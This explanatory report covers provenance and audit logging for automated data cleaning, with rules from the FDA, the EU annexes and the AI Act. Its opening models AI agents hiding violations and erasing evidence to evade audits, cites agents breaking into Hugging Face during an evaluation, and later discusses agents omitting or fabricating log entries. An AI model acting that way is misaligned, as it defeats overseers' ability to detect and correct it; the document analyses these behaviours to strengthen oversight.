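where *g* is what the agent gains, *h* is the cost of hiding the action, *r* is the chance of an audit, *q* is the chance that an audit finds the violation, and *S* is the penalty. Suppose the penalty is 10. An open violation costs nothing to hide, and an audit finds it 90% of the time. A hidden one costs 2 to hide, and an audit finds it 30% of the time. With these invented numbers, two agents with different gains respond to audits as follows:

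| Chance of an audit | Agent that gains 3 | Agent that gains 6 | Chance of catching each remaining violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Violates openly | Violates openly | 18% |
| 50% | Complies | Violates and hides it | 15% |

The extra audits deter one agent and lead the other to hide its violation. That agent is then less likely to be caught, even though audits are two and a half times as common. One violation is still better than two, so this isn't an argument against auditing. But an overseer who sees detected violations fall can't assume that actual violations have fallen as much. Gans and Holden also show that an agent that continues to violate can do more harm than before.

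Larger penalties can solve this if some evidence survives. To deter the agent that gains 6, the audit rate *r* must be at least (*g* − *h*)/(*qS*) for both the open and the hidden violation. With a penalty of 10, the hidden one would require an audit rate of 133%, which is impossible. With a penalty of 100, auditing about 13% of the time is enough. Courts can't raise fines this way because people have limited money, but a provider can set a penalty of any size in an agent's training objective.

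If the agent can erase all the evidence by giving up 2, *q* is zero and the violation is worth 6 − 2 = 4, whatever the penalty or the number of audits. For the vaccine store, checking the archive daily instead of monthly doesn't help if the controller has already replaced the 10.2 everywhere. The provider has to make erasure harder or impossible, for example by storing original values where the controller has no write permission, or make violations less attractive. If the agent got 5 for stopping and reporting a fault, the violation would gain it only 1 more, which is less than the 2 it gives up to erase the evidence.

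The audits also have to be unpredictable. Suppose the agent can give up 0.5 of its payoff to find out whether an audit is coming, and then violates only if there is none. The provider would have to audit about 92% of the time to deter the agent that gains 6, and a larger penalty wouldn't lower that figure. Rare audits with severe penalties are therefore the most vulnerable to leaks, and a calendar entry for the inspector's visit could be enough to reveal an audit.

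Gans and Holden apply their model to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. Most of the tasks the agents had discussed had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Only a correct answer earned credit, and the worst penalty the agents expected was losing that credit, so trying an unauthorised route was never worse than stopping.

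The model predicts what an agent would do if it understood the audits and responded to the penalty. Those are strong assumptions, and Gans and Holden acknowledge that a penalty on paper need not change which action an agent prefers. An agent that runs on the provider's computers may also use none of its own resources to hide something. Hochberg adds that a monitor sometimes flags honest work. Once an agent gains more from hidden cheating than from open cheating on impossible tasks, a larger penalty can stop the hidden cheating only if the monitor flags it more often than honest work. The developer can't establish that from the monitor's flags alone.

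### The case for a shared model

A good forecasting model may also be the best available cleaner, because it can use information that a simple outlier rule ignores, such as the state of the compressor. Suppose the sensor's errors have a standard deviation of 0.4 °C and the model's have one of 0.2 °C, with no connection between them. The blend with the smallest expected error gives the prediction a weight of

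*a* = 0.4² / (0.4² + 0.2²) = 0.8.

The blended value has a standard deviation of about 0.18 °C, so it is more accurate than either the sensor or the model. A controller should probably use it.

But it is a poor standard for testing the model. The model's true mean squared error is 0.2² = 0.04. It appears to be 0.008 when measured against the blended values, a fifth of the true value. Measured against the original readings, it appears to be 0.20, five times the true value, because that figure includes the sensor's own errors. An engineer who knows that the sensor's error variance is 0.16 can subtract it from 0.20 and get the right answer, so the original readings allow a better test even though they are less accurate than the cleaned ones.

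Weather forecasters have a similar problem. They combine forecasts with observations to estimate the current state of the atmosphere. These estimates tend to favour the forecasting centre's own model, so forecasters compare later forecasts with the observations as well as the estimates.

Switching to a different cleaning model may help less than it seems. A second model trained on the same archive has learned from the same healthy periods, and may reject the same warm spell. If *n* models have errors of equal size, and every pair has a correlation of *ρ*, averaging them reduces the error only as much as averaging

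*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent models would. Nine models with a correlation of 0.44 are worth about two. Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) concerns the same problem in panels of language models that evaluate other systems' work.

A weaker independent cleaner could therefore make the vaccine store's data worse and still miss the errors that matter most. A second probe with its own power supply would be more useful, because its readings don't depend on what either model learned. The controller can then use the blended values while engineers score its performance against the original readings from both probes.

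## What a usable change log contains

Engineers can score a controller against original readings only if the archive has kept those readings and a record of what the cleaning software did to each one. A full log entry might look like the one below if the software used the median rule described earlier to replace the vaccine store's reading at minute 35. The names, dates and versions are invented.

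| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Entry number | 2 |
| Reading | Main probe, 1 March 2026, 02:35 UTC |
| Original value | 10.2 °C |
| New value | 5.1 °C, flagged "estimated" |
| Rule | Reject readings more than 3 scaled median absolute deviations from the hour's median, and substitute the median |
| Reason | Distance from median 5.1 °C, limit 0.44 °C |
| Software and model version | store-clean 2.3.1, settings file 14, no language model |
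| Time of change | 1 March 2026, 03:10 UTC |
| Responsible agent | Account cleaner-01, on behalf of the facilities engineer; no human review |
| Confidence | 0.91 that the probe was faulty |
| Raw file | raw/2026-03-01.csv, row 32, plus the file's fingerprint |
| Value sent to the controller | 10.2 °C |

A reviewer can recalculate the distance and the limit from the raw file, which would be impossible if the recorded reason were just "outlier". The confidence of 0.91 depends on the earlier assumption that faulty probes are ten times as common as real warm spells, so the settings file has to include that assumption. The last field is easy to forget, but if the controller didn't respond, it rules out the cleaning software as the cause.

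### A common vocabulary for provenance

Organisations that exchange data also need to be able to read each other's records. PROV, the W3C model mentioned at the start, gives them a shared vocabulary for entities (things such as files or values), activities and agents. Gil and Miles (2013), in *PROV Model Primer*, explain the named relations that connect them:

| PROV relation | Meaning in the vaccine store |
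|---|---|
| used | The cleaning run read 10.2 and the hour's nine other readings |
| wasGeneratedBy | The run produced the value 5.1 |
| wasDerivedFrom | The 5.1 depends on the ten readings |
| wasAssociatedWith | The cleaning program carried out the run |
| actedOnBehalfOf | The program worked for the facilities engineer |
| wasAttributedTo | The program is responsible for the 5.1 |

PROV can also record times and the plan that an agent followed, which here is the median rule. It treats every revision as a new entity, so 10.2 and 5.1 remain separate even if the database has only one cell for them. But a PROV record may describe the original value without storing it, and then no one can recover the 10.2 from the record after the software overwrites it.

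The model also has limits for AI agents. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, notes that PROV cannot directly express that a piece of evidence supports or contradicts a claim. Suppose the log gives "probe fault" as the reason for a change, but a second probe also read 10 °C. PROV can list both readings as inputs, but the log needs an extra relation to show that the second reading contradicts the stated reason.

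Database researchers ask a narrower question about how a particular result depends on particular rows. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) distinguishes three kinds of answer. For example, a report might combine temperature readings with a door log to list each date on which the store was above 8.0 °C while its door was open. The three high readings are *r*₃₀, *r*₃₅ and *r*₄₀, and a single row in the door log, *d*, covers the whole warm spell.

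Why-provenance lists the sets of rows that are each enough to put a result in the report. For 1 March these are {*r*₃₀, *d*}, {*r*₃₅, *d*} and {*r*₄₀, *d*}. How-provenance also shows how the rows combine, with multiplication for rows needed together and addition for alternatives:

*r*₃₀*d* + *r*₃₅*d* + *r*₄₀*d* = *d*(*r*₃₀ + *r*₃₅ + *r*₄₀).

An auditor can see from this that the date stays in the report if the software changes one or two of the high readings, but disappears if the software deletes *d*, even if all three readings are intact. Where-provenance identifies the cell that a value was copied from. If the report prints 10.2, its where-provenance is the temperature cell for minute 35. The 5.1 has no where-provenance because the software calculated it.

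Cheney and colleagues also show that two queries that always return the same results can differ in all three kinds of provenance. A log therefore needs to include the version of the code that ran, not just a description of what the code was supposed to do.

### Four ways to keep the record

An archive can hold this information in several forms, and each leaves something out:

| Design | What an inspector finds for minute 35 | Main weakness |
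|---|---|---|
| Flag beside the value | 5.1, marked "estimated" | Needs a second field for 10.2, and can't show a series of changes |
| Append-only raw layer with derived copies | 10.2 in the raw file and 5.1 in the copy | Gives no reason for the change |
| Reversible script | The exact rule, ready to rerun or undo | Needs the raw file or the saved originals |
| Event log | Each change with its time, reason and agent | Misses any program that doesn't write to it |

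An append-only layer lets software add data but not change or delete it. The logger writes its readings there, and cleaning programs produce separate copies. This layer is the most important of the four because an inspector can use the raw file to find every later change, even if all the other records are wrong.

A script that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit can be reversed by arithmetic, but the median rule, like the median filter described earlier, can't. An undo function for the median rule works only if the script saves the values it replaces.

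In *TabClean* (2026), a language model writes reusable Python programs to repair the data instead of editing every value itself. *AutoDCWorkflow* (2024) has a model plan a series of operations for the cleaning tool OpenRefine, which carries out and logs each one.

The designs work best together. The raw layer preserves the evidence, the script and event log explain the changes, and the flag warns people who will never open the raw data or the log. Doing all this for individual values used to add high overhead, but *In-Memory Indexing and Querying of Provenance in Data Preparation Pipelines* (2025) describes a method that provides each value's history more efficiently by tracking whole records and adding column-level details.

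### What OpenRefine's exported recipes leave out

OpenRefine, a free program with a spreadsheet-like interface, keeps good records but can still export an incomplete one. It stores a history of operations so that users can undo them, and users can export this history as a "recipe" to apply to other files. *or2yw* (Parulian, Li and Ludäscher, 2021) distinguishes prospective provenance, the general procedure for cleaning, from retrospective provenance, the details of one particular run. In its example, "split the date column" is prospective, and the number of cells this changed, 16,959, is retrospective.

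An OpenRefine recipe is meant for reuse, so it leaves out edits to single cells, which wouldn't make sense in another file. Li, Ludäscher and Zhang found in *Towards More Transparent, Reproducible, and Reusable Data Cleaning with OpenRefine* that even the history visible to users showed only that such an edit had happened, not what it was. In their example, a user corrects the German word "FRUHSTUCK" to "FRÜHSTÜCK". The recipe contains the old and new spellings if the user applies the correction to the whole column, but omits the correction if the user edits one cell. When OpenRefine groups similar spellings and merges them, the recipe lists the replacements but not the method used to choose them.

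*Modeling Provenance and Understanding Reproducibility for OpenRefine Data Cleaning Workflows* (McPhillips, Li and colleagues, 2019) adds that recipes omit the first step, in which the program reads the original file and can turn a blank into a zero. OpenRefine records later changes in full in its internal project files, so archiving the whole project preserves them. But an engineer who corrected 10.2 by hand and sent an inspector only the recipe would have left out the one change the inspector needed, probably without realising it. These studies date from 2021 or earlier, so newer versions of OpenRefine may export more.

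Recording changes cell by cell also shows whose cleaning worked. In *Collaborative Data Cleaning Framework*, Parulian and Ludäscher (2024) added errors to a table of Chicago Airbnb listings and had three scripts simulate human curators. In one half of the table, the second curator repaired none of the 363 errors in latitude, longitude and room type, and the third then repaired all of them. The researchers could tell because their record linked each change to a curator and they still had the correct values.

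Parulian and Ludäscher also trained a model to predict listing prices from different versions of the table. Its typical error was 212.6 with the original data and 207.4 when average values replaced the corrupted ones. They warn that this may not generalise, but it is a reason not to judge a cleaned record by how well a model performs on it, since the better score came from data known to be less accurate.

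### Why replaying the prompt isn't enough

A change log needs more than the prompt and the model's name to record a language model's edit, because running the prompt again often fails to reproduce it. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) describes sending the same request, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", to an open model 1,000 times. Even when set to always choose the most likely next token, which removes deliberate randomness, the model gave 80 different answers. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

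The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server handles several users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. If two tokens are almost equally likely, the resulting tiny differences can decide which one the model picks, and the rest of the output may change too.

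Changing the software can have a larger effect. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) kept the model, prompts and settings the same but switched the component that computes attention, a central step in these models. This changed the text of 39% to 55% of answers to maths problems, depending on the model and the length limit. Repeated runs with the same component differed less than 1% of the time. For one model, the first difference typically came around character 224. A single-number edit should therefore be much more stable than these figures suggest, but an agent that regenerates a whole file writes thousands of characters.

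Exact replay is possible. When Thinking Machines Lab used versions of the calculations that don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The method is slower, and in a separate test 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the developers of the serving software SGLang later cut the overhead to about 34%. But an inspector still needs the same model and compatible software and hardware. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that cloud providers may silently replace the model behind an unchanged name, in which case the customer can't rerun the old one.

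Storing the edit itself takes a few bytes and avoids the problem. The prompt, model version and serving software are still worth keeping, because an investigator can use them to test whether the change was a fluke, by running the prompt 1,000 times and counting how often the model turns 10.2 into 5.1.

### Hash chains

A log of edits is useful only if nobody can rewrite it undetected. One protection is a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. The same input always gives the same fingerprint, and a good function makes it practically impossible to find a different input with the same one. In a hash chain, each fingerprint covers both the new entry and the previous fingerprint.

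The following formula is far too simple to be secure, but it shows the principle. Let *v*ᵢ be the original value in tenths of a degree. The fingerprint *f*ᵢ is the last three digits of

37 × *f*ᵢ₋₁ + *v*ᵢ, starting from *f*₀ = 0.

The table shows the chain for the store's three replaced readings and what happens if someone later changes the original value in entry 2 from 10.2 to 7.2 to hide the breach.

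| Entry | Original value | Calculation | Fingerprint | Fingerprint after tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6 | 37 × 0 + 96 = 96 | 096 | 096 |
| 2 | 10.2 | 37 × 96 + 102 = 3,654 | 654 | 624 |
| 3 | 9.4 | 37 × 654 + 94 = 24,292 | 292 | 182 |

Entry 3 gets a new fingerprint even though nobody has changed it. An inspector who wrote down 292 beforehand will notice the tampering by recalculating the chain. A real log would hash every field of each entry, including the reason and the time.

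An inspector who has no earlier copy of the last fingerprint can't tell from the chain alone whether someone has rewritten the log, because anyone who can rewrite the file can also recalculate 624 and 182 to make the new chain consistent. The cleaning software must therefore be able only to add entries, and someone who doesn't depend on its results should hold the keys and deletion rights.

An outside witness gives stronger protection. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source logging tool for AI agents whose witness periodically stores the number of entries and the latest fingerprint. For the vaccine store, these would be 3 and 292. The witness must be outside the operator's control, because, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes, an append-only log that the operator runs in its own environment still requires others to trust the operator. The operator could also rewrite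 entries added since the last checkpoint, so hourly checkpoints are better than monthly ones.

Halo-record stores fingerprints of raw inputs and a redacted summary. This protects privacy but would be a poor choice for a cleaning log, because a fingerprint can confirm that a surviving copy of the original is genuine but can't be used to recover the original if no copy survives.

### Merkle trees

To check entry 2 against the last fingerprint in a chain, an inspector has to work through everything logged after it. That is slow for a log with millions of entries. A Merkle tree arranges the fingerprints so that one entry can be checked with only a few of them. For the same three entries, it works like this:

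1. The software hashes each entry separately, giving fingerprints *A*, *B* and *C*.
2. It hashes *A* and *B* together to get *D*.
3. It hashes *D* and *C* together to get the root, *R*, and sends *R* to the witness.

To prove that the 10.2 entry is in the log, the operator gives the inspector that entry along with *A* and *C*. The inspector hashes the entry to get *B*, hashes *A* and *B* to get *D*, then hashes *D* and *C*. If the result matches the witness's *R*, the entry is genuine. The inspector never has to see the other two entries, which helps if they contain private data.

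The operator can also prove that the log has only been added to. Suppose a fourth entry arrives with fingerprint *E*. The software hashes *C* and *E* to get *F*, then *D* and *F* to get a new root. The inspector can use *D*, *C* and *E* to calculate both the old root and the new one, which shows that the first three entries are unchanged.

With three entries this saves almost nothing, but the proof grows only with the logarithm of the log's size, so a log of a million entries needs about 20 fingerprints. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, designed a tree-based log of this kind for auditors who don't trust the logger. *Right to History* (2026) cites their result that a log of 80 million events needs a proof of only 3 KB. The method is well tested, since public logs built on Merkle trees already cover billions of the certificates that web browsers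 use to identify sites.

### What an intact log can't prove

Hash chains and Merkle trees show that an entry hasn't changed since a witness recorded its fingerprint, but not that the entry was true or that the software logged every change. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident log for AI agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that this gap can't be closed by checking only the log. In the vaccine store, for example, the cleaner might have replaced only 9.6 and 9.4 and logged both changes, or it might also have replaced 10.2 without logging it. The log would be identical in both cases, with the same valid fingerprints, so reading it can't reveal which happened. Zhao cites an experiment in which researchers injected 28 omissions and fabrications into logs kept by an agent's own software. A hash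 chain detected none of them, while a separate log kept outside that software detected all 28.

The remedy is a second record that the cleaner doesn't write. For the vaccine store, the raw layer can be that record if the logger writes to it directly. A program then compares the raw and cleaned files. Every difference must have a log entry, and every entry must match a difference.

Under Zhao's scheme, an auditor can find a claim such as "the log lists every change made in March" supported, contradicted or undecidable. One difference without a log entry is enough to contradict it. To support it, the auditor needs raw files for the whole month and must account for every difference. If a day's raw file is missing and the auditor has found no unlogged change elsewhere, the claim is undecidable, and the auditor should report which file is missing. It seems right that support requires more evidence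 than contradiction, but an operator could lose a file on purpose to get a verdict of "undecidable" instead of "contradicted". Zhao recommends reporting a lost log as a failure in its own right.

Approvals should also come from a system that the cleaner doesn't control, because an entry reading "approved by the pharmacist" in the cleaner's own log proves only that the cleaner wrote it. Each approval should name the exact change, such as 10.2 to 5.1 at minute 35, although even then the pharmacist may have approved it without reading it.

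Comparing files can't reveal that the raw file was already misleading, as it is when a device filters the signal before storing it or a controller blows cold air at the probe. The stated reason for a change may also be false even though both values are correct. To test "probe fault", an investigator needs other evidence, such as a calibration record or readings from the second probe.

### Cost, volume and unread logs

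People often object that all this takes too much storage. Consider 1,000 vaccine stores, each with one probe that takes a reading every five minutes, for a total of about 105 million readings a year. Suppose each reading takes 24 bytes for the value, time and sensor number, the software changes 1% of the readings, and each log entry takes 1 KB. If a language model makes the changes, suppose the archive also keeps 20 KB of prompt and output for each change. The last row of the table shows 1,000 vibration sensors, which produce far more data because each takes 10,000 two-byte readings a second. The costs assume that storage is $0.30 per gigabyte per year.

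| One year of data | Size | Cost of storing it for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Raw temperature readings | 2.5 GB | $0.76 |
| Log of changes | 1.1 GB | $0.32 |
| Prompts and outputs | 21 GB | $6.31 |
| Raw vibration readings | 631,000 GB | $189,000 |

For the vaccine stores, storage costs are negligible, even with several backups. Computing the fingerprints also takes little time. *Agent Flight Recorder* aims for less than a millisecond per event, which would come to under 18 minutes of processing a year for the fleet's million or so changes. Staff time to set up and maintain the system would cost far more. Smoothing changes almost every reading, but if the raw layer holds the inputs, the log needs only one entry per run, with the filter's settings and how it treats gaps.

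The objection is serious for the vibration sensors, but the operator could answer it with tiered retention. Suppose the archive keeps all raw data for 30 days, then only a random 1% and a short stretch around each logged change. Not counting those stretches, it would hold about 58,000 GB after a year, which would cost about $17,000 a year to store. The comparison between raw and cleaned data has to happen within the 30 days, because the archive won't save a stretch of raw data around a change that the cleaner didn't log. The archive should also keep fingerprints of the files it deletes, so that an inspector can verify any copy that turns up elsewhere. For personal data, such as recordings of patients, privacy limits retention more than cost does.

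Logs that nobody reads are a harder problem. The temperature fleet would produce about 2,900 log entries a day, and reading them at one a minute would take 48 hours. Brian Kuan, who wrote Halo-record and hopes to fund it by selling a witness service, makes a similar point to Zorz about the break-in at Hugging Face. The agents took roughly 17,600 actions. Reading through them at the same speed would take someone twelve days without a break.

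If a program compares every value and counts the changes made under each rule, people don't need to read most entries. They should read every entry where a value that broke a limit was replaced by one that doesn't. This check would have caught all three changes in the vaccine store. They can read a random sample of the rest, and reading sixty entries a week takes an hour. If 5% of the changes are unjustified, the week's sample has a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 0.1% are, the chance is about 6%, so sampling works for common faults but can't replace the targeted check for rare, serious ones. Someone other than the operator should draw the sample, and only after the witness has stored the fingerprint, so that nobody can alter the chosen entries first.

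## What laws and standards require

Suppose the cleaning software replaces the vaccine store's reading of 10.2 °C at minute 35 with 5.1 °C. An overseer would want to know whether each rule requires keeping the original reading, whether it requires logging the change, and whether the log must give a reason. With automated cleaning, an overseer would also need to know whether these duties still apply if the software changes the reading before it reaches the official record.

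### US drug rules

Part 11 of title 21 of the US Code of Federal Regulations covers electronic records that drug law requires companies to keep, so it would apply if the store belonged to a vaccine manufacturer. Its main paragraph on audit trails, 11.10(e) in eCFR's *Controls for closed systems*, requires secure, time-stamped, computer-generated trails of "operator entries and actions that create, modify, or delete electronic records". Changes must not obscure earlier information. The company has to keep the trail for at least as long as the record, but the trail doesn't have to include a reason for each change.

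If an operator typed 5.1 over the 10.2, the paragraph would plainly apply. It applies less clearly when a scheduled program makes the change at 03:10, because the only operator involved may be the engineer who set up the program months earlier. But the sentence about not obscuring earlier information doesn't mention operators, so it probably requires the 10.2 to be kept even if the change needs no entry in the audit trail. If the logger corrects the reading before storing anything, though, there is no earlier record to obscure.

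The FDA goes further in its 2018 guidance on data integrity, expecting companies to design their processes so that nobody can modify required data without leaving a record of the change. It treats data as a record as soon as a company generates it to meet a manufacturing requirement. A program that cleaned readings in memory and saved only the result would therefore be hard to defend.

The guidance also covers a laboratory practice that closely resembles data cleaning. In chromatography, an instrument separates a sample into its components and plots a peak for each. Software then calculates the amount of each component from the area under its peak, which depends on where the software sets the peak's start and end. An analyst who doesn't like the result can change those settings and process the same data again. The FDA wants the laboratory to keep every result, not just the final one, along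 with the settings used. It also wants a justification for the reprocessing, whereas Part 11 does not require a reason for changes.

FDA guidance isn't binding, however, and the agency has held back on enforcing Part 11 itself. In 2003 it announced that it would use discretion in enforcing several of the rule's requirements, including those for audit trails. Companies still had to comply with the older record-keeping rules underlying Part 11, such as the requirement that laboratory records contain complete data from all tests, and in practice much of the legal obligation comes from these rules.

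Inspectors look for altered test data, as in the well-known case of Able Laboratories, a generic drug maker in New Jersey. In 2005 they reported that staff there had replaced failing results with passing ones, partly by changing sample weights and data-processing methods. The company recalled all its products, and four former employees later pleaded guilty to federal charges. People committed this fraud, but an automated cleaning program that adjusted the same settings to reduce the number of "outliers" could produce the same records without anyone intending to deceive.

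*FDA cites Amazon and others for selling unapproved drugs*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, describes recent FDA warnings to drugmakers over violations that still included falsified laboratory data. In a commentary for an industry association, Buta calls 11.10(e) one of the most under-implemented requirements for regulated computer systems. He writes that many teams log who changed what and when, and assume that is enough.

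The biggest gap is in data from outside the company. According to a summary by the digital medicine society DiMe, the FDA doesn't intend to check whether outside sources, such as hospitals' health-record systems, comply with Part 11. The sponsor of a clinical trial is still responsible for the quality and integrity of everything it submits. But if a hospital's software has filled in a missing blood pressure reading without flagging it, the sponsor may have no way to tell that the number wasn't measured.

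These rules may change. The FDA Group, a consultancy, reports that the US government's regulatory agenda of 3 July 2026 includes a proposed update to Part 11. *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads* (Eglovitch, 2026) warns that agencies often miss the dates in these agendas, sometimes by years. *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the FDA's drug centre also plans guidance on checking AI-based software used in drug manufacturing and clinical research. That guidance would be a good place to settle whether a program counts as an operator.

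### Europe's revised Annex 11

The European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011) is the annex on computerised systems in the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP). A draft replacement, PIC/S's *Annex 11*, came out for consultation in July 2025. PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates, prepared the draft with the EU's inspectors.

| | 2011 text | 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
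| Is an audit trail expected? | Companies should consider one, based on a risk assessment | Yes, wherever users can create, change or delete data |
| What should it cover? | "all GMP-relevant changes and deletions" | "all manual user interactions" |
| Old and new values | Not mentioned, though printouts supporting the release of a batch should show whether data has changed | Both |
| Reason for a change | Someone should document it | The software should ask the user for it |
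| Switching the trail off | Not mentioned | Only an administrator with no manufacturing role may do so, and this must create an entry |

The draft is stricter in almost every row, but its audit trail requirement covers less. The 2011 wording includes any relevant change, whether a person or a program makes it, while the draft's wording covers only changes people make by hand. If the final version keeps the word "manual", a company could log every change its staff make and leave out those made by the program that replaces 10.2 with 5.1 every night. Deleting that word would fix most of the problem, but the clause about prompting the user for a reason would also need an equivalent for software, such as recording the rule it applied and the limit the reading exceeded.

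An inspector could still object to the missing entry. The draft defines an audit trail as a record that lets people reconstruct how an electronic record was created, modified or deleted, and that definition isn't limited to manual changes. The draft also relies on ALCOA+, a list of qualities that regulators expect of data. The letters stand for attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate, and the plus adds complete, consistent, enduring and available. The FDA guidance uses the first five.

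The ALCOA+ principles "original" and "accurate" can conflict in a cleaned record. The 10.2 is the original value, but the 5.1 may be more accurate, so an archive needs both to satisfy both principles. ALCOA+ is too general to settle whether the log needs an entry for each automated change, and a company that wanted to avoid logging these changes could cite the more specific clause about manual interactions.

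The draft's alarm rules also offer some protection. Software should log every alarm automatically, with its date and time, and staff doing regulated work should not be able to edit the log. If the store has an 8.0 °C alarm that uses the original readings, the log will record the breach at minute 30 even if the temperature record later shows 5.1 °C. If the alarm uses cleaned readings, it will not go off. The draft doesn't specify which readings alarms should use, so a buyer should ask the supplier.

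The two versions also differ on moving data between systems, when cleaning often happens. The 2011 text calls for checks that data "are not altered in value and/or meaning" during migration. The draft's clause on migration calls for a validated process but omits that phrase. Under the draft, companies should verify data moved to an archive before deleting the old copy, for example by comparing checksums (digital fingerprints). This check protects whatever values are in the system at that point, including any that software has already substituted for the originals.

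The UK regulator, the MHRA, addresses processing more directly. Under its 2018 guidance on data integrity, audit trails and retained records should allow an inspector to reconstruct all data processing, whether or not the company reports the output. If someone processes the same data several times with different settings, the repeated processing should be visible too. This wording would cover the median rule in the vaccine store without anyone having to settle who the operator was.

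### Annex 22 and the question of language models

PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a second draft from July 2025, covers AI models in drug manufacturing whose use directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It would probably cover a trained model that repairs manufacturing data, but it wouldn't cover the median rule, which an engineer programmed without training it on data. The draft Annex 11 doesn't expressly require a log of what that rule changes.

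Annex 22 is strictest about the data that companies use to test a model. Companies should specify any pre-processing in advance, so that no one can adjust the cleaning after seeing the results, and explain why it reflects real conditions. They should document and fully justify "any cleaning or exclusion", keep the test data, and protect it with an audit trail that logs each access and change. A company that left the store's three high readings out of a test would have to write down why.

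However, the audit trail starts protecting the test data once it enters the company's controlled store. If an upstream program has already replaced 10.2 with 5.1, the company will preserve the 5.1, and the draft doesn't expressly require it to keep the earlier version. An inspector would have to rely on the documented justification, which the company can write only if it knows the program made the change.

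The draft also restricts companies to models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input. It states that generative AI and language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". A language-model agent could not clean critical manufacturing data under this wording, however good its log was.

Many respondents to the consultation opposed a categorical ban. They preferred rules based on the risk of each use and the controls around it, according to Paris (2026) in *European GMP Regulations*. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) agreed to reconsider, and it scheduled a workshop for 30 June and 1 July 2026, according to GMP-Publishing's *Annex 22*. The argument for flexibility is good, because a language model that only proposes corrections for a person to approve is less dangerous than one that writes them directly into the record.

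But critics of the ban may underrate how it helps inspectors, who can rerun a fixed, deterministic model on the original values to check what it did. That check often fails with a language model, so if the final text allows such models, it should also require companies to store every edit.

Human approval cannot fully replace an audit trail. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a consultant describes an AI tool that rated the seriousness of manufacturing deviations. Quality staff approved each rating, and each looked reasonable. They didn't notice that the tool had never rated a deviation at one site as high-risk until they compared several months of ratings. The model's training data included nothing from that site. Someone approving temperature corrections one by one could similarly miss that every correction moved a reading from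 above the limit to below it.

Neither annex was final when last reported on. The EMA had received about 2,900 comments on Annex 11 and 1,300 on Annex 22. *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (EMA, 2026) sets a target of the last quarter of 2026 for sending both final texts to the European Commission. On 4 November, Pharmaceutical Online described Annex 22 as still a consultation draft. The 2011 version of Annex 11 applies until the Commission publishes a new one.

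### The EU AI Act

Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage their training, validation and testing data properly. This requirement explicitly covers cleaning, along with labelling, updating, enrichment and aggregation. Providers must also describe their cleaning methods, such as outlier detection, in the technical documentation "where relevant".

This duty requires a provider to describe a method but not to keep the values it changed. A provider could comply with one sentence stating the median rule. A regulator could learn from that sentence that the method is risky for rare events, but could not use it to find out how many readings were changed or to recover the 10.2.

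Article 10 gives providers a reason to clean more, because it requires data sets to be "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". That is sensible for training a model, since placeholders for missing data, such as −999, aren't useful as training values. But a provider can make a data set look complete by filling its gaps, and the article doesn't expressly require the provider to flag the filled values. Regulators can demand access to the data sets behind a high-risk system, but they will receive only the cleaned versions if the provider hasn't kept the originals.

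Article 12 requires logging of events that help people identify risks or monitor a system in use. A replaced reading could well qualify, especially if it hid a breach of a safety limit, but the Act leaves this to the provider's judgement. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as software that searches for a face in a database. Those logs must include the input data for each search that led to a match.

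Even that requirement may not cover the original data. The Act defines input data as data that a system receives or directly acquires and uses to produce its output. If a separate program sharpens a camera image before the search, the sharpened image is the input. An investigator who wanted to know whether the sharpening had changed the face would need the original image, which the Act doesn't require anyone to log.

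The retention periods widen the difference between methods and values:

| What the provider keeps | Minimum period | What an investigator would learn about minute 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | 10 years after the system goes on the market | How the provider cleaned its development data |
| Automatic logs | Generally six months | Possibly that the software replaced 10.2 with 5.1, if the provider chose to log such changes |
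| Original values from before cleaning | None specified | Nothing, unless the provider kept them voluntarily |

Organisations that use a high-risk system must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Other laws can change this period, and data protection law may require a shorter one for personal data. An investigator who arrives eight months after an incident might therefore find a thorough description of the cleaning method but no record of what the software did on the day. After a serious incident, the Act bars a provider from altering the system in ways that could affect the investigation until it has informed the authorities. This rule protects the system but does not cover readings that the software had already replaced.

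These duties have been postponed. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Most systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The vaccine store's controller probably isn't high-risk, because the list of sensitive uses covers the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity but not the cooling of medicines.

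### Voluntary standards

Organisations can also adopt standards, which customers sometimes require. The best known for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, which sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems. One of its controls calls for a documented process for recording where data comes from, over the life of both the data and the system. Another calls for documented criteria for choosing how to prepare data. A third calls for keeping event logs at least while the system is in use.

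All three apply at the level of the organisation. An auditor who certifies a company against the standard checks that it has these processes and follows them. A company that chose to record provenance once for each data set could pass without a log of individual changes. It can also leave out a control if it justifies the decision. But the standard's guidance includes updates and transformations of data in its definition of provenance, which supports logging each change.

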